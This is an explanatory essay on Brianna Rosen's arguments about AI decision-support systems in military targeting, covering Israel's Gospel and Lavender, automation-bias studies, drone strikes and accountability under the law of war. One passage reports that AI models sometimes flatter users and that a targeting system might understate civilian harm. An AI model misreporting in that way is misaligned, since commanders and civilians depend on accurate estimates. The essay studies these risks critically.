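# Brianna Rosen on human judgment and accountability in AI-enabled warfare

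## Who is Brianna Rosen, and which military uses of AI concern her?

Brianna Rosen is a researcher and former US government official who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), drones and the law of war. Since 2023, much of her writing has been about software that armed forces already use in combat to analyse intelligence and propose targets, which a human commander then approves or rejects. She argues that this software can weaken the judgment of the people who rely on it, and that governments have given it too little attention while focusing on a long dispute over weapons that attack without human approval.

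Rosen spent about a decade in the US government, including posts at the National Security Council (the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy) and in the Office of the Vice President. She holds a doctorate in public policy from Oxford. As of October 2026, the *Brianna Rosen* page at Just Security, a law and policy forum at New York University School of Law, lists her as an executive editor there and as executive director of the Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy. An undated profile from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also titled *Brianna Rosen*, instead lists her as the institute's research director for frontier security and puts her fellowship at Just Security in the past. Her profile at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government lists three papers with the institute between March and May 2026, so she certainly worked with it that year.

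Rosen served at the National Security Council under President Obama. Drone strikes increased in his first years in office, and the laws and policies that should govern them became one of her main research subjects. She said in a Carnegie Council podcast interview, *When the War Machine Decides* (2024), that her work on military AI grew out of that research.

### How a target reaches a commander

In *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, Rosen (2024) lists logistics, intelligence collection, wargaming, target identification and weapons among the military uses of AI. She objects to treating them as one category, as if AI were like ballistic missiles. A rule that suits one use may be worthless for another. She is most concerned about the use of AI in targeting, the process by which armed forces decide what to attack.

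Targeting doctrine varies between countries, but Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense the process described in several published manuals into four phases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. First, commanders set the aims of the campaign. Staff then identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack. Next, forces carry out the mission, which includes finding the target again before striking it. Finally, staff assess the effect. In practice, the phases overlap and later ones feed back into earlier ones.

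Most of what worries Rosen happens before the mission begins. Analysts collect intelligence such as intercepted calls, satellite images and drone video. An analyst then nominates a person or place, which means proposing it as a target and attaching the evidence. Other staff check whether the identification is sound, who else is nearby and what damage a given bomb would do to neighbouring buildings. A military lawyer advises, and a commander with the necessary authority then approves the strike, rejects it or sends it back for more work. The US drone programme involved even more people. Rosen told Carnegie Council that several intelligence agencies, the Defense and State Departments and the White House all contributed to the process.

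An AI decision-support system is software that analyses intelligence and suggests targets or courses of action, leaving the decision to a person. It can be used at nearly every one of these steps. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo for IAPS. Analysts ask the system to find and rank targets in an area. The system combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite imagery of concealed vehicles and civilians' social media posts about unusual movement. It returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians for each target. An analyst picks one target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft or other launch platforms with munitions.

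Then new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for new options using only the forces already in position. The available munition has a larger blast radius, so the system supplies a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the added danger against the chance that the target escapes.

Nothing goes wrong in this example, and people make the decision. But before the commander looks, software has already produced the list, ordered it and generated the strike options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". A commander will find it much harder to notice what is missing from the screen than to refuse what is on it.

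AI appeals to armed forces because it can reduce the labour needed for targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, describe a demonstration by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the company Palantir. A team of 20 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The comparison does not show whether the targets were any better or worse, but it suggests that far fewer people may now handle the evidence before a target reaches the commander.

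### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. It matches what its sensors detect against a target profile that people programmed in advance. It does not have to contain AI; Blanchard and Bruun note that some classifications include landmines.

An autonomous weapon acts only while forces carry out the mission, whereas a decision-support system may contribute to targeting from the first sifting of intelligence onwards. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier may fire at once, but the same mistake by a decision-support system kills nobody unless a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the risk from autonomous weapons direct and the risk from decision-support systems indirect, but add that the distinction can blur in practice. An operator who approves every suggestion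 without examining it is formally making decisions, but it is hard to say what that operator contributes.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons and requires rigorous testing of lethal autonomous systems before deployment. It does not cover software that generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this omission to a "flawed presumption" that systems which only advise leave human judgment intact.

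### What the law asks of the people who decide

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, places three duties on those who plan and approve attacks. To see what these duties involve, suppose a decision-support system puts a three-storey building near the top of its list as a suspected arms depot, because lorries arrive there at night and a phone once used by an enemy supply officer has connected nearby.

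Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. Lorries arriving at night could indicate an arms depot or a bakery, so staff have to establish which it is. Proportionality is the duty to avoid excessive civilian harm. If the building holds weapons but five families live upstairs, the commander must weigh the families' expected deaths and injuries against the concrete military advantage of destroying the weapons, and call off the strike if the harm would be excessive. Precautions are feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, such as obtaining newer images, finding out whether the phone has changed hands, choosing a smaller bomb, or waiting until the families are out.

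In her 2024 War on the Rocks article, Rosen calls it "largely correct" that existing law can regulate AI in military operations, since AI is a tool and the duties fall on whoever uses it. She worries about how the tool affects the people who must carry out those duties. Operators who rely on it without question may mistake civilians for combatants and attack them, which breaches distinction. If they do so often enough, she adds, their strikes may kill civilians out of proportion to the military gain. In the invented case, if the harm estimate missed two of the five families, a commander who weighed proportionality conscientiously would still get it wrong.

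The legal scholars Dorsey and Bo reach a similar view through a closer study of the law. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) examines reports of Israel's use of such systems since October 2023. Dorsey and Bo argue that the software plays a growing part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

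### The lesson from drones

Rosen bases much of what she expects from AI on the history of armed drones. Obama-era officials promoted drone strikes as "legal, ethical, and wise", reasoning that precise weapons would save lives. In her Carnegie Council interview, she draws two lessons from that history.

One concerns how often states use force. Rosen argues that drones made force easier to use, so the United States used it in more places and for longer. In her view, public debate at the time missed this larger effect and focused on whether it was ethical to kill from a distance without risk to one's own side. More than two decades on, the United States was still conducting strikes outside recognised war zones, with no end in sight. The persistence of the strikes is documented, but it is harder to settle how much of it was due to drones and how much to the policy of pursuing al-Qaeda wherever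 its members went.

Her other lesson is that a precise weapon is only as good as the intelligence behind it, and her example is a US strike in Kabul. On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone hit a white Toyota Corolla there. US Central Command announced that it had eliminated an imminent threat to the airport from the local branch of Islamic State. Nineteen days later Central Command's commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and called it a "tragic mistake", as Roll Call (2021) reported. The dead included Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American humanitarian organisation, and children as young as two.

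The Air Force Inspector General, Lieutenant General Sami Said, investigated the strike. According to the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, he found confirmation bias (the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes), breakdowns in communication and errors of execution, but no wrongdoing or negligence. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that the errors included failing to notice a child just before the strike.

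All of these are human failings, so the Kabul strike is limited evidence about AI. It shows that an accurate missile doesn't correct a false belief about who is in the car, but not whether software would make such beliefs more common. A program could conceivably have spotted the child. Rosen acknowledged to Carnegie Council that AI could in principle reduce civilian harm, for instance if commanders used the time it saves to review targets more carefully, but she doubts that they will.

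Her reason is that AI brings greater speed and scale to the same faults. The process for approving drone strikes was slow and involved many agencies, yet it still let mistakes through, and she said that doing without it would be "a complete disaster". With AI, staff may face many more target nominations and have less time for each. If every agency runs its own algorithms on its own data, an early error can grow as it passes through several layers of analysis. People may also trust a result more because a machine produced it. In her summary, drones lowered the threshold for using force, and AI is increasing "the pace and scale of killing".

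### Why she calls autonomy "the wrong question"

For more than a decade the international argument about military AI centred on whether to ban lethal autonomous weapons and how to keep a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve an action before it is carried out. Rosen told Carnegie Council that this was "the wrong question". She said everyone already agrees that a human should be in the loop, but few can explain what the phrase requires in practice. She argued that AI was already contributing to civilian harm in Gaza with humans fully in the loop. She compared the advice in a Bloomberg headline, to fear autonomous weapons rather than AI in war, to saying "Don't fear the drone program; just fear the drones."

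Rosen sees risks in autonomous weapons. Her first essay on the subject, Just Security's *AI and the Future of Drone Warfare*, responded to Replicator, a Pentagon plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, and much of it deals with drone swarms. But she wrote that "the largest shift will be the least visible", as algorithms sift intelligence and compile target lists for people to approve. She objects to giving autonomous weapons priority over these uses of AI, and to rules that cover only autonomous weapons.

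Rules on autonomous weapons leave out many military uses of AI. In Just Security's *Unhuman Killings*, Rosen pointed out that the autonomous weapons treaty the UN Secretary-General wanted by 2026 would probably not cover Gospel, an Israeli system that generates targets, because Gospel is neither fully autonomous nor a weapon. The same gap appeared in early 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" and kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Neither ban covers software that proposes targets to a person. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen (2026) noted reports that the Pentagon was relying extensively on Anthropic's model Claude in its war with Iran at the time. She wrote that neither policy nor law had adequately addressed what AI below the threshold of lethal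 autonomy means for civilians.

Her criticism fits the diplomacy of 2023 better than later talks. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that singles out decision-support systems for attention. Rosen, who chaired a panel there, reported in Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) an emerging consensus that debate had focused on autonomous weapons for too long. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that policy on decision support draw on that older debate, particularly on human oversight and accountability, and they consider it equally defensible to negotiate on the two subjects together or separately. Pentagon policy changed more slowly than the diplomacy, and in April 2026 Directive 3000.09 still left out decision support.

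### Her main texts

- October 2023: *AI and the Future of Drone Warfare*, Just Security. The drone essay, with four proposals for US policy.
- December 2023: *Unhuman Killings*, Just Security. On Gaza, ending with twelve questions about Israel's targeting systems.
- March 2024: *When the War Machine Decides*, Carnegie Council. An interview with Arthur Holland Michel, and her fullest comparison of AI with drones.
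- August 2024: *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, War on the Rocks. On the limits of law, and on intelligence agencies that escape military rules.
- September 2024: *From Principles to Action*, Carnegie Council. On the Seoul summit and how to put its principles into practice.
- 6 March 2026: *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, University of Oxford. On why a company's contract terms cannot stand in for public rules.
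- 9 April 2026: *AI Decision Support Systems*, IAPS. The memo with Bill Anderson-Samways, on how these systems fail and what the Pentagon should change.

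## Why does she think human approval of each target is not enough?

In March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command promised that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same statement, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, he said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Rosen thinks this speed undermines the promise. Someone who approves a strike needs time to check the evidence and the willingness to disagree with it, and she argues that AI-assisted targeting erodes both.

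### More targets, less time for each

Rosen makes this argument most fully in a December 2023 Just Security essay on Gaza, which begins with the number of targets AI can produce. She quotes Aviv Kochavi, who headed the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) until January 2023, as saying that "in the past, we would produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year". Once the army activated an AI system in its 2021 campaign there, he said, the system produced 100 targets in a day, and Israel attacked half of them. (Rosen later told Carnegie Council that AI had also produced the 50 a year, which confuses Kochavi's comparison of targeting before and after AI.) The comparison may overstate the software's effect, since intelligence staff would probably find targets faster in wartime by any method.

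The pace rose again after October 2023. The IDF credited its "target factory" with more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days, or about 440 a day. Rosen says the IDF attacked roughly 25,000 targets in just over two months, more than four times as many as in previous Gaza wars. Neither figure separates the targets AI proposed from those analysts found without it.

A longer target list also includes different kinds of people. In earlier wars, Rosen writes, Israel would run out of known combatants and military sites. Analysts had limited time and little reason to spend it on junior fighters whose deaths would hardly affect the war. Software makes analysts' time less of a limit, so the list extends further down the ranks. In an April 2024 interview, Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, she went further, saying that Israel was now pursuing people with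 tenuous connections to Hamas or none at all.

Every name on the longer list needs the same checks, so if the number of analysts, commanders and lawyers stays the same, each name gets less of their time. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government, told NPR that as targeting speeds up, reviews become "more and more constrained" in the judgment people can exercise. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics made a similar complaint at a Washington hearing in September 2026.

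Rosen also points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without challenging it or looking for contrary information, which she calls "rampant" in crises such as war. A reviewer with little time and a confident recommendation on the screen will tend to agree, and human review then "begins to look increasingly perfunctory". The reviewer can still refuse, but Rosen argues that the process gives them little reason to.

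She also doubts the quality of the recommendations that human reviewers receive. She cites a 2021 report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which found that the IDF had kept no records of targets that its analysts examined and rejected. Its algorithms had billions of pieces of intelligence on what militants do, but no examples of activity that looked suspicious and turned out to be innocent, such as a bakery taking deliveries at night. A system trained this way has trouble learning to tell militant activity from innocent activity that resembles it. It is unknown whether the army had fixed the problem by 2023.

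### What happens to the reviewer's judgment

In a 2026 memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that automation bias is especially likely when a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation, because the operator has no intermediate result to question. Confirmation bias, which also contributed to the Kabul strike, makes the problem worse. They also describe "cognitive offloading," in which operators leave the reasoning as well as the sorting of data to the system, and do so more as the system improves. Operators may eventually lose the skill to make the assessment unaided ("deskilling").

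The software may add to the problem, because experimenters have found that advanced AI models sometimes give users the answers they want. The memo warns that a targeting system might understate civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. A commander who already believes that a building is an arms depot would then see a high ranking and a low harm estimate, and nothing would prompt the commander to look again. The memo does not estimate how often any of this happens in a real headquarters.

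### The reports about Lavender

The most detailed public account of such a review process is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine published four months after Rosen's essay. Lavender is an Israeli system that marks people as targets, whereas Gospel marks buildings and other objects. Abraham's sources in the Israeli army said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that early in the war officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, enough to confirm that the person was male. According to the investigation, the army proceeded although the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

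The IDF rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, saying that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the "system" as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It has since repeated that trained people make the decisions, most recently in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. The denial is narrower than it may sound, because the army's own website had already confirmed that it used Gospel to "produce targets at a fast pace".

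Outside experts disagree about the reported 20-second reviews. Mimran and his colleague Dahan argue that AI contributes only to the first step, after which operational, legal and intelligence authorities each examine the target, according to a survey of the debate in the Lieber Institute's *Israel-Hamas 2024 Symposium* (2024). The survey also noted that the IDF had not disclosed how long its reviews took. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite later Washington Post reporting and call the story of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They read the use of Lavender as reflecting how much certainty commanders had decided to require. According to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, nobody can settle such claims without access to the systems.

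Rosen told Responsible Statecraft that automation bias was "clearly at play" whether or not the 20-second claim held up. That conclusion is hasty, because if commanders told officers they didn't need to check targets, the officers may have been following orders rather than trusting the machine. She is more persuasive about the 10% error rate. That rate depends on who counts as a militant, and if the army trained the system on broad signs such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a Hamas member or moving house often, the true rate could be much higher.

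### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 people as targets, roughly the number of targets that US forces struck in Iran in the first 24 hours, as reported in Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*. Suppose also that 10% of the nominations are wrong. That makes 100 errors. If reviewers catch half of them, they wrongly approve the other 50. In general:

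wrongful approvals = nominations × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

| Nominations | Wrong nominations (10%) | Wrongful approvals if reviewers catch 90% | If they catch 50% | If they catch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 250 | 400 |

With five times the nominations and equally good reviewers, there are five times as many wrongful approvals. To keep the number at 50, reviewers would have to catch 90% of errors instead of half, and they would have a fifth of the time for each case unless the army hired more of them. One person can get through 1,000 nominations in under six hours at 20 seconds each, but would need about 42 eight-hour shifts at 20 minutes each.

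More accurate software keeps mistaken approvals from rising only if its error rate falls as fast as the list grows. If the error rate halves to 5% while nominations rise to 5,000, reviewers who catch half the errors still approve 125 wrong targets. A commander who watched only the percentage of mistaken approvals could easily miss an increase in their number. If the error rate stays at 10% and reviewers catch half the errors and approve everyone else, about 5% of approved targets are wrong at either volume.

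The result depends heavily on the share of errors that people catch. That share is not publicly known for Gaza, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments.

### Do people defer to the machine?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in International Studies Quarterly in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, drawn from the public, not the military. Each participant judged ten times whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each judgment. In most rounds, participants then received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

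People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, which rose to 25% for people with a middling background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Some may have switched to the right answer, so these are not error rates. Participants also switched more on the harder rounds, which fits Rosen's claim about pressure, but the increase was about the same after human advice. When the adviser was described as extensively tested, participants followed the human more often than the AI.

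Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the earlier sample aged 25 or under. The cadets had some military training but were not yet experienced officers. On the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

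The study also found that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44% to 45% of trials. This figure may overstate distrust, because it counts anyone who did not switch answers and, judging by the number of trials, seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI.

A targeting cell that did as well as the cadets would catch more than 90% of errors. But the cadets gave an answer before they saw any advice, and on the easier rounds the picture contained everything they needed. An officer who opens a Lavender file sees the machine's answer first, and may have to search intercepts and phone records to find out that it is wrong.

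*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to the setting that worries Rosen. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from AI, especially if the expected civilian harm was high. More detailed information closed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is one study with clear limits. The experiments don't show how many false nominations these personnel would catch if hundreds arrived every day.

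Other results differ on how much people defer to AI. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, and found that participants reversed their judgments when a robot randomly disagreed with them. But simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre suggest that people may sometimes ignore an AI tool's data entirely.

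Real accidents also support her view that human approval is not enough. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) reports that in 2003, US Patriot missile crews trusted automated threat classifications over contrary human observations, which contributed to two shootdowns of friendly aircraft. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

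This evidence does not support the assumption that automation bias is always present in war, and the study of Israeli personnel counts directly against Rosen's claim that it is "clearly at play". Her conclusion can still hold without automation bias, because a reviewer who distrusts the software but has 20 seconds and no instruction to look further will miss most errors that take longer to find.

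### Options the commander never sees

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, thinks people debating bias miss a deeper problem. A biased commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In what Talbert calls the "triage trap", the system has already filtered out the alternatives, and the commander can only approve or reject the target that remains. Training commanders to be sceptical will not help much, because they have no other targets to compare it with.

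He gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system was watching hotel cameras for a member of the opposing team, who left by a side exit with his head lowered and in a simple disguise. Although nothing had malfunctioned, the system demoted that camera's feed and promoted more confident matches from elsewhere. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised the man's uneven walk only after another sensor suggested that he had left.

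This develops the memo's claim that software shapes a decision before the human reaches it. It also shows a limit of the aircraft identification experiments, which showed every participant the evidence and so could not detect this kind of omission. Talbert's evidence is thin, since it rests largely on one exercise and on contested reporting about Lavender. Human staffs have also always filtered what reaches a commander, but a commander can ask an analyst what they left out. It is less clear that a commander can do the same with a ranked list.

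Even perfect review would not address one of Shereshevsky's worries. The law permits armies to attack enemy fighters but does not oblige them to, and armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot find every target. Houston Cantwell, a retired US general, described choosing to hold back in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. In Afghanistan in 2010, he and his wingman could lawfully have bombed buildings from which fighters were shooting at an American convoy. They held off for fear of killing townspeople, and a gunship dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later.

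Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that when a system can supply 50 lawful targets a day, one practical limit on destruction disappears. The total destruction might then be appalling even if each approval was correct. They present this as theory, not as a finding.

### Would fewer civilians have died without AI?

The case for AI is that it can also search for reasons not to strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a Palantir tool that makes operators check the area around a proposed target against lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Its engineers want to add phone locations and recent photographs because the standard lists go out of date. Lauren Spink of CIVIC thinks such tools could help armed forces reduce civilian casualties, but sees a tension between AI's speed and checking thoroughly who is nearby.

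Handing work to a machine can also be safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees with Rosen that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security. But she points out that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches because the flight computer makes fewer mistakes. The comparison is limited because a bad launch is obvious at once, while an army may never learn that a man it killed was a civilian.

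Rosen grants that AI could in principle reduce civilian harm. One Israeli scholar calculated that civilians made up more than 60% of the dead in the first two months of the war in Gaza, compared with 30% to 40% in campaigns since 2012. Rosen's essay lists explanations other than AI for the deaths. Hamas hides among civilians and under their homes. Israeli officials admitted hitting targets that they would once have thought not worth the risk to bystanders. The army used bombs with large blast radii, and US intelligence assessed that nearly half of its munitions were unguided, though the IDF says that a clear majority were precision-guided. Rosen adds that AI could also have contributed alongside these causes.

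The looser rules and heavy bombs seem to explain the share of civilians among the dead better than AI does, because they raise the number of bystanders killed in each strike, no matter who chose the target. AI has more to do with the number of strikes. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a Washington Post investigation that found the IDF used AI to keep up the pace after it had exhausted its prewar list of targets. The army also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for one Hamas operative from one to 15. The two changes compound each other, since a looser rule leads to more deaths when it applies to more targets.

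Ben Daniel (2026) goes furthest, arguing in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI allowed Israel to kill more Palestinians than ever before and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On this view, approving each target individually is worse than inadequate, because it lends each strike a legitimacy that the campaign as a whole lacks.

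But commanders create the demand for targets, not software. A former senior US military official told Defense One (2026) that in every conflict the prepared list runs down after about two weeks and commanders start asking for more. Shereshevsky regards it as an open question whether, without AI, Israel would have struck less or bombed as heavily on worse information. Rosen told Carnegie Council that she could imagine "no counterfactual" in which AI had saved lives there. That claim is less well founded than her concession in the same interview that nobody knows how much of the death toll is due to AI.

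## Who answers for a wrongful death in an AI-assisted strike?

When a reviewer approves the wrong target and civilians die, someone should find out why and hold anyone at fault to account. Rosen expects AI to make this harder. Her 2023 essay on drones warns of an "accountability gap" with autonomous drones, in which nobody answers for wrongful harm. She has since made much the same complaint about software that only advises. Her complaint combines three problems: nobody can explain the machine's output, nobody can identify the person at fault, and outsiders cannot prove that a machine was involved.

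### Explanation, blame and proof

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand and state why a system produced a given output. Rosen argues in Just Security that military AI lacks it because the software often contains a company's secrets, changes as it learns from new data, and is too complex for any one person to understand. Government secrecy makes the problem worse, because military and intelligence agencies build their own classified tools and do not share the underlying assumptions even with key policymakers. The public has never known much about drone strikes, and Rosen predicted that the officials who oversee them would now know little as well.

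She is also concerned about traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards which data, systems and people led to a decision. She gave Carnegie Council the example of an intelligence judgment for the president on whether Russia will invade Ukraine. If several agencies used AI in preparing that judgment, it becomes very difficult to work out what part AI played.

A system can be traceable without being explainable. Engineers may not know why a model rated a building as a likely arms depot, but still have a log of the rating, the images behind it and the officer who accepted it. That log would often show who should have caught a mistake. Human analysts can't fully explain their hunches either, but investigators can question them and read their files. Scattered or missing records therefore seem a more serious obstacle to accountability than opaque algorithms.

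Blame is hard to assign because so many people contribute to a strike. The analyst relied on the software, the commander relied on the analyst, and the engineer who built the software never saw the target. Rosen predicted that Pentagon officials would be able to blame machines for "tragic mistakes". She told Carnegie Council that when nobody fully understands how a decision came about, probably nobody will answer for it. An army can still make whoever approves a strike answerable for it, but it would be unfair to punish an officer who had no means of spotting the error.

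Rosen points out that AI need not change a weapon's physical signature, and that many systems switch between modes with and without it. An observer who finds missile fragments cannot tell whether software proposed the target. She argues that this makes rules on military AI much easier to evade than conventional arms control. The difficulty of detecting AI matters less for deciding whether a particular strike was lawful, because the duties to verify a target and spare civilians are the same either way.

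### Where she thinks the law falls short

The United States, Britain and Russia, among other states, maintain that international humanitarian law is sufficient to regulate lethal autonomous weapons. Rosen finds that view "largely correct", but she calls it a "pernicious myth" that existing law is enough to ensure responsible use across the whole range of military AI. These positions are compatible because a state that bombs the wrong house with help from software breaks the same rule as before, but that rule does not cover how to test the software or what records to keep.

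One gap Rosen identifies is in the legal checks required before a system enters use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review whether new "weapons, means or methods of warfare" would break the law. A new missile clearly needs a review, but software that ranks buildings for the missile to hit may not, because the software isn't a weapon. Rosen writes only that such systems "would not necessarily" be subject to the same rules, and a lawyer could argue that software which changes how an army selects targets is part of a method of warfare. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

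Rosen also worries about intelligence agencies. More than 50 countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on military AI, but its non-binding principles cover only their "military organizations". The CIA or Israel's Mossad could therefore use AI to identify targets for military action without following those principles. She adds that humanitarian law is not the appropriate law for intelligence activities that merely contribute to military operations.

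This gap is narrower than it sounds, because the forces that carry out a strike must still verify the target, whoever proposed it. But verification can fail even when AI plays no part, as it did in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing the building housed a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that the databases meant to catch such errors did not show the embassy at its new address.

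Finally, Rosen wants human rights law to govern military AI outside armed conflict, for example in drone strikes far from any recognised war zone. Human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, whereas soldiers in war may generally attack enemy fighters on sight. She fears that without the stricter standard, the exceptional rules of war will become normal. The UN General Assembly said in March 2024 that states must not use AI that cannot comply with human rights law, but its resolution is non-binding and does not explicitly mention military or intelligence uses. In 2023 Rosen had gone further, urging states to reaffirm human rights law within armed conflict, though she acknowledged that its relationship to the law of war is disputed. The United States would be hard to persuade because it has long denied that its main human rights treaty binds it abroad.

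### What a court could do

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a wrongful act. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must show that the accused intentionally directed an attack against civilians. An officer who bombs a bakery, honestly believing it is an arms depot, did not intend to attack civilians. A mistake of fact is a defence under the statute if it removes the required intention or knowledge, so even a careless mistake is seldom a war crime.

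The harder case is an officer who suspects that the building is a bakery and attacks anyway. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that this can include recklessness. The Rome Statute is usually read as requiring more than recklessness. In a 2021 article on autonomous weapons, the legal scholar Marta Bo examined whether the statute's crime of attacking civilians could cover people who knowingly take such risks.

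Targeting software makes that question more pressing. Suppose a commander knows that 10% of the names on a list of 1,000 are wrong and tells staff not to check them. The commander can sincerely say that any one person on the list was probably a combatant, even though wrongful deaths are practically certain across the whole list. Criminal trials usually concern particular attacks, so a prosecutor might struggle to use that near-certainty to prove intent to kill a particular civilian.

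Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are also liable for crimes by troops under their effective command if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent. But a subordinate must have committed a crime, and if the analyst and the pilot both made honest mistakes, neither did. Software cannot commit one either. To hold the commander liable in that case, the law would have to punish the decision to use a badly tested system or to leave too few people to check it. US military law already comes closer to this, since it punishes dereliction of duty even when it results from neglect.

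AI makes the least difference to the responsibility of states. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, generally without proof that any individual meant harm. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare made states responsible for all acts of people in their armed forces and liable to compensate for violations. A state is still responsible when a soldier follows an algorithm's suggestion. It doesn't matter which officer or program introduced the error, as long as they all served the same state.

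Holding a state responsible is also difficult, for reasons older than AI. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law when its forces make a reasonable mistake about a target, and few courts can compel a powerful state to pay. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. China had enough influence to obtain this response, but most bereaved families have no government that powerful to press their claims.

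### Would anyone answer if humans had made the mistake?

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, objects that human error leaves the same gap. Much in American practice supports his objection. The inquiry into the Kabul drone strike found no wrongdoing or negligence. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, explained that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

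Heller's objection is persuasive about criminal punishment. If an honest mistake by a human analyst is not a crime, it is hard to see why the same mistake should become one because a program suggested it. The objection has less force against Rosen's concerns about explanation and proof. Investigators in Kabul and Kunduz could ask the people involved what they saw and why they believed it. When software has discarded the alternatives before anyone looks, the people involved may have nothing to tell investigators. A faulty program can also repeat an error across thousands of targets, far more than a tired analyst would affect.

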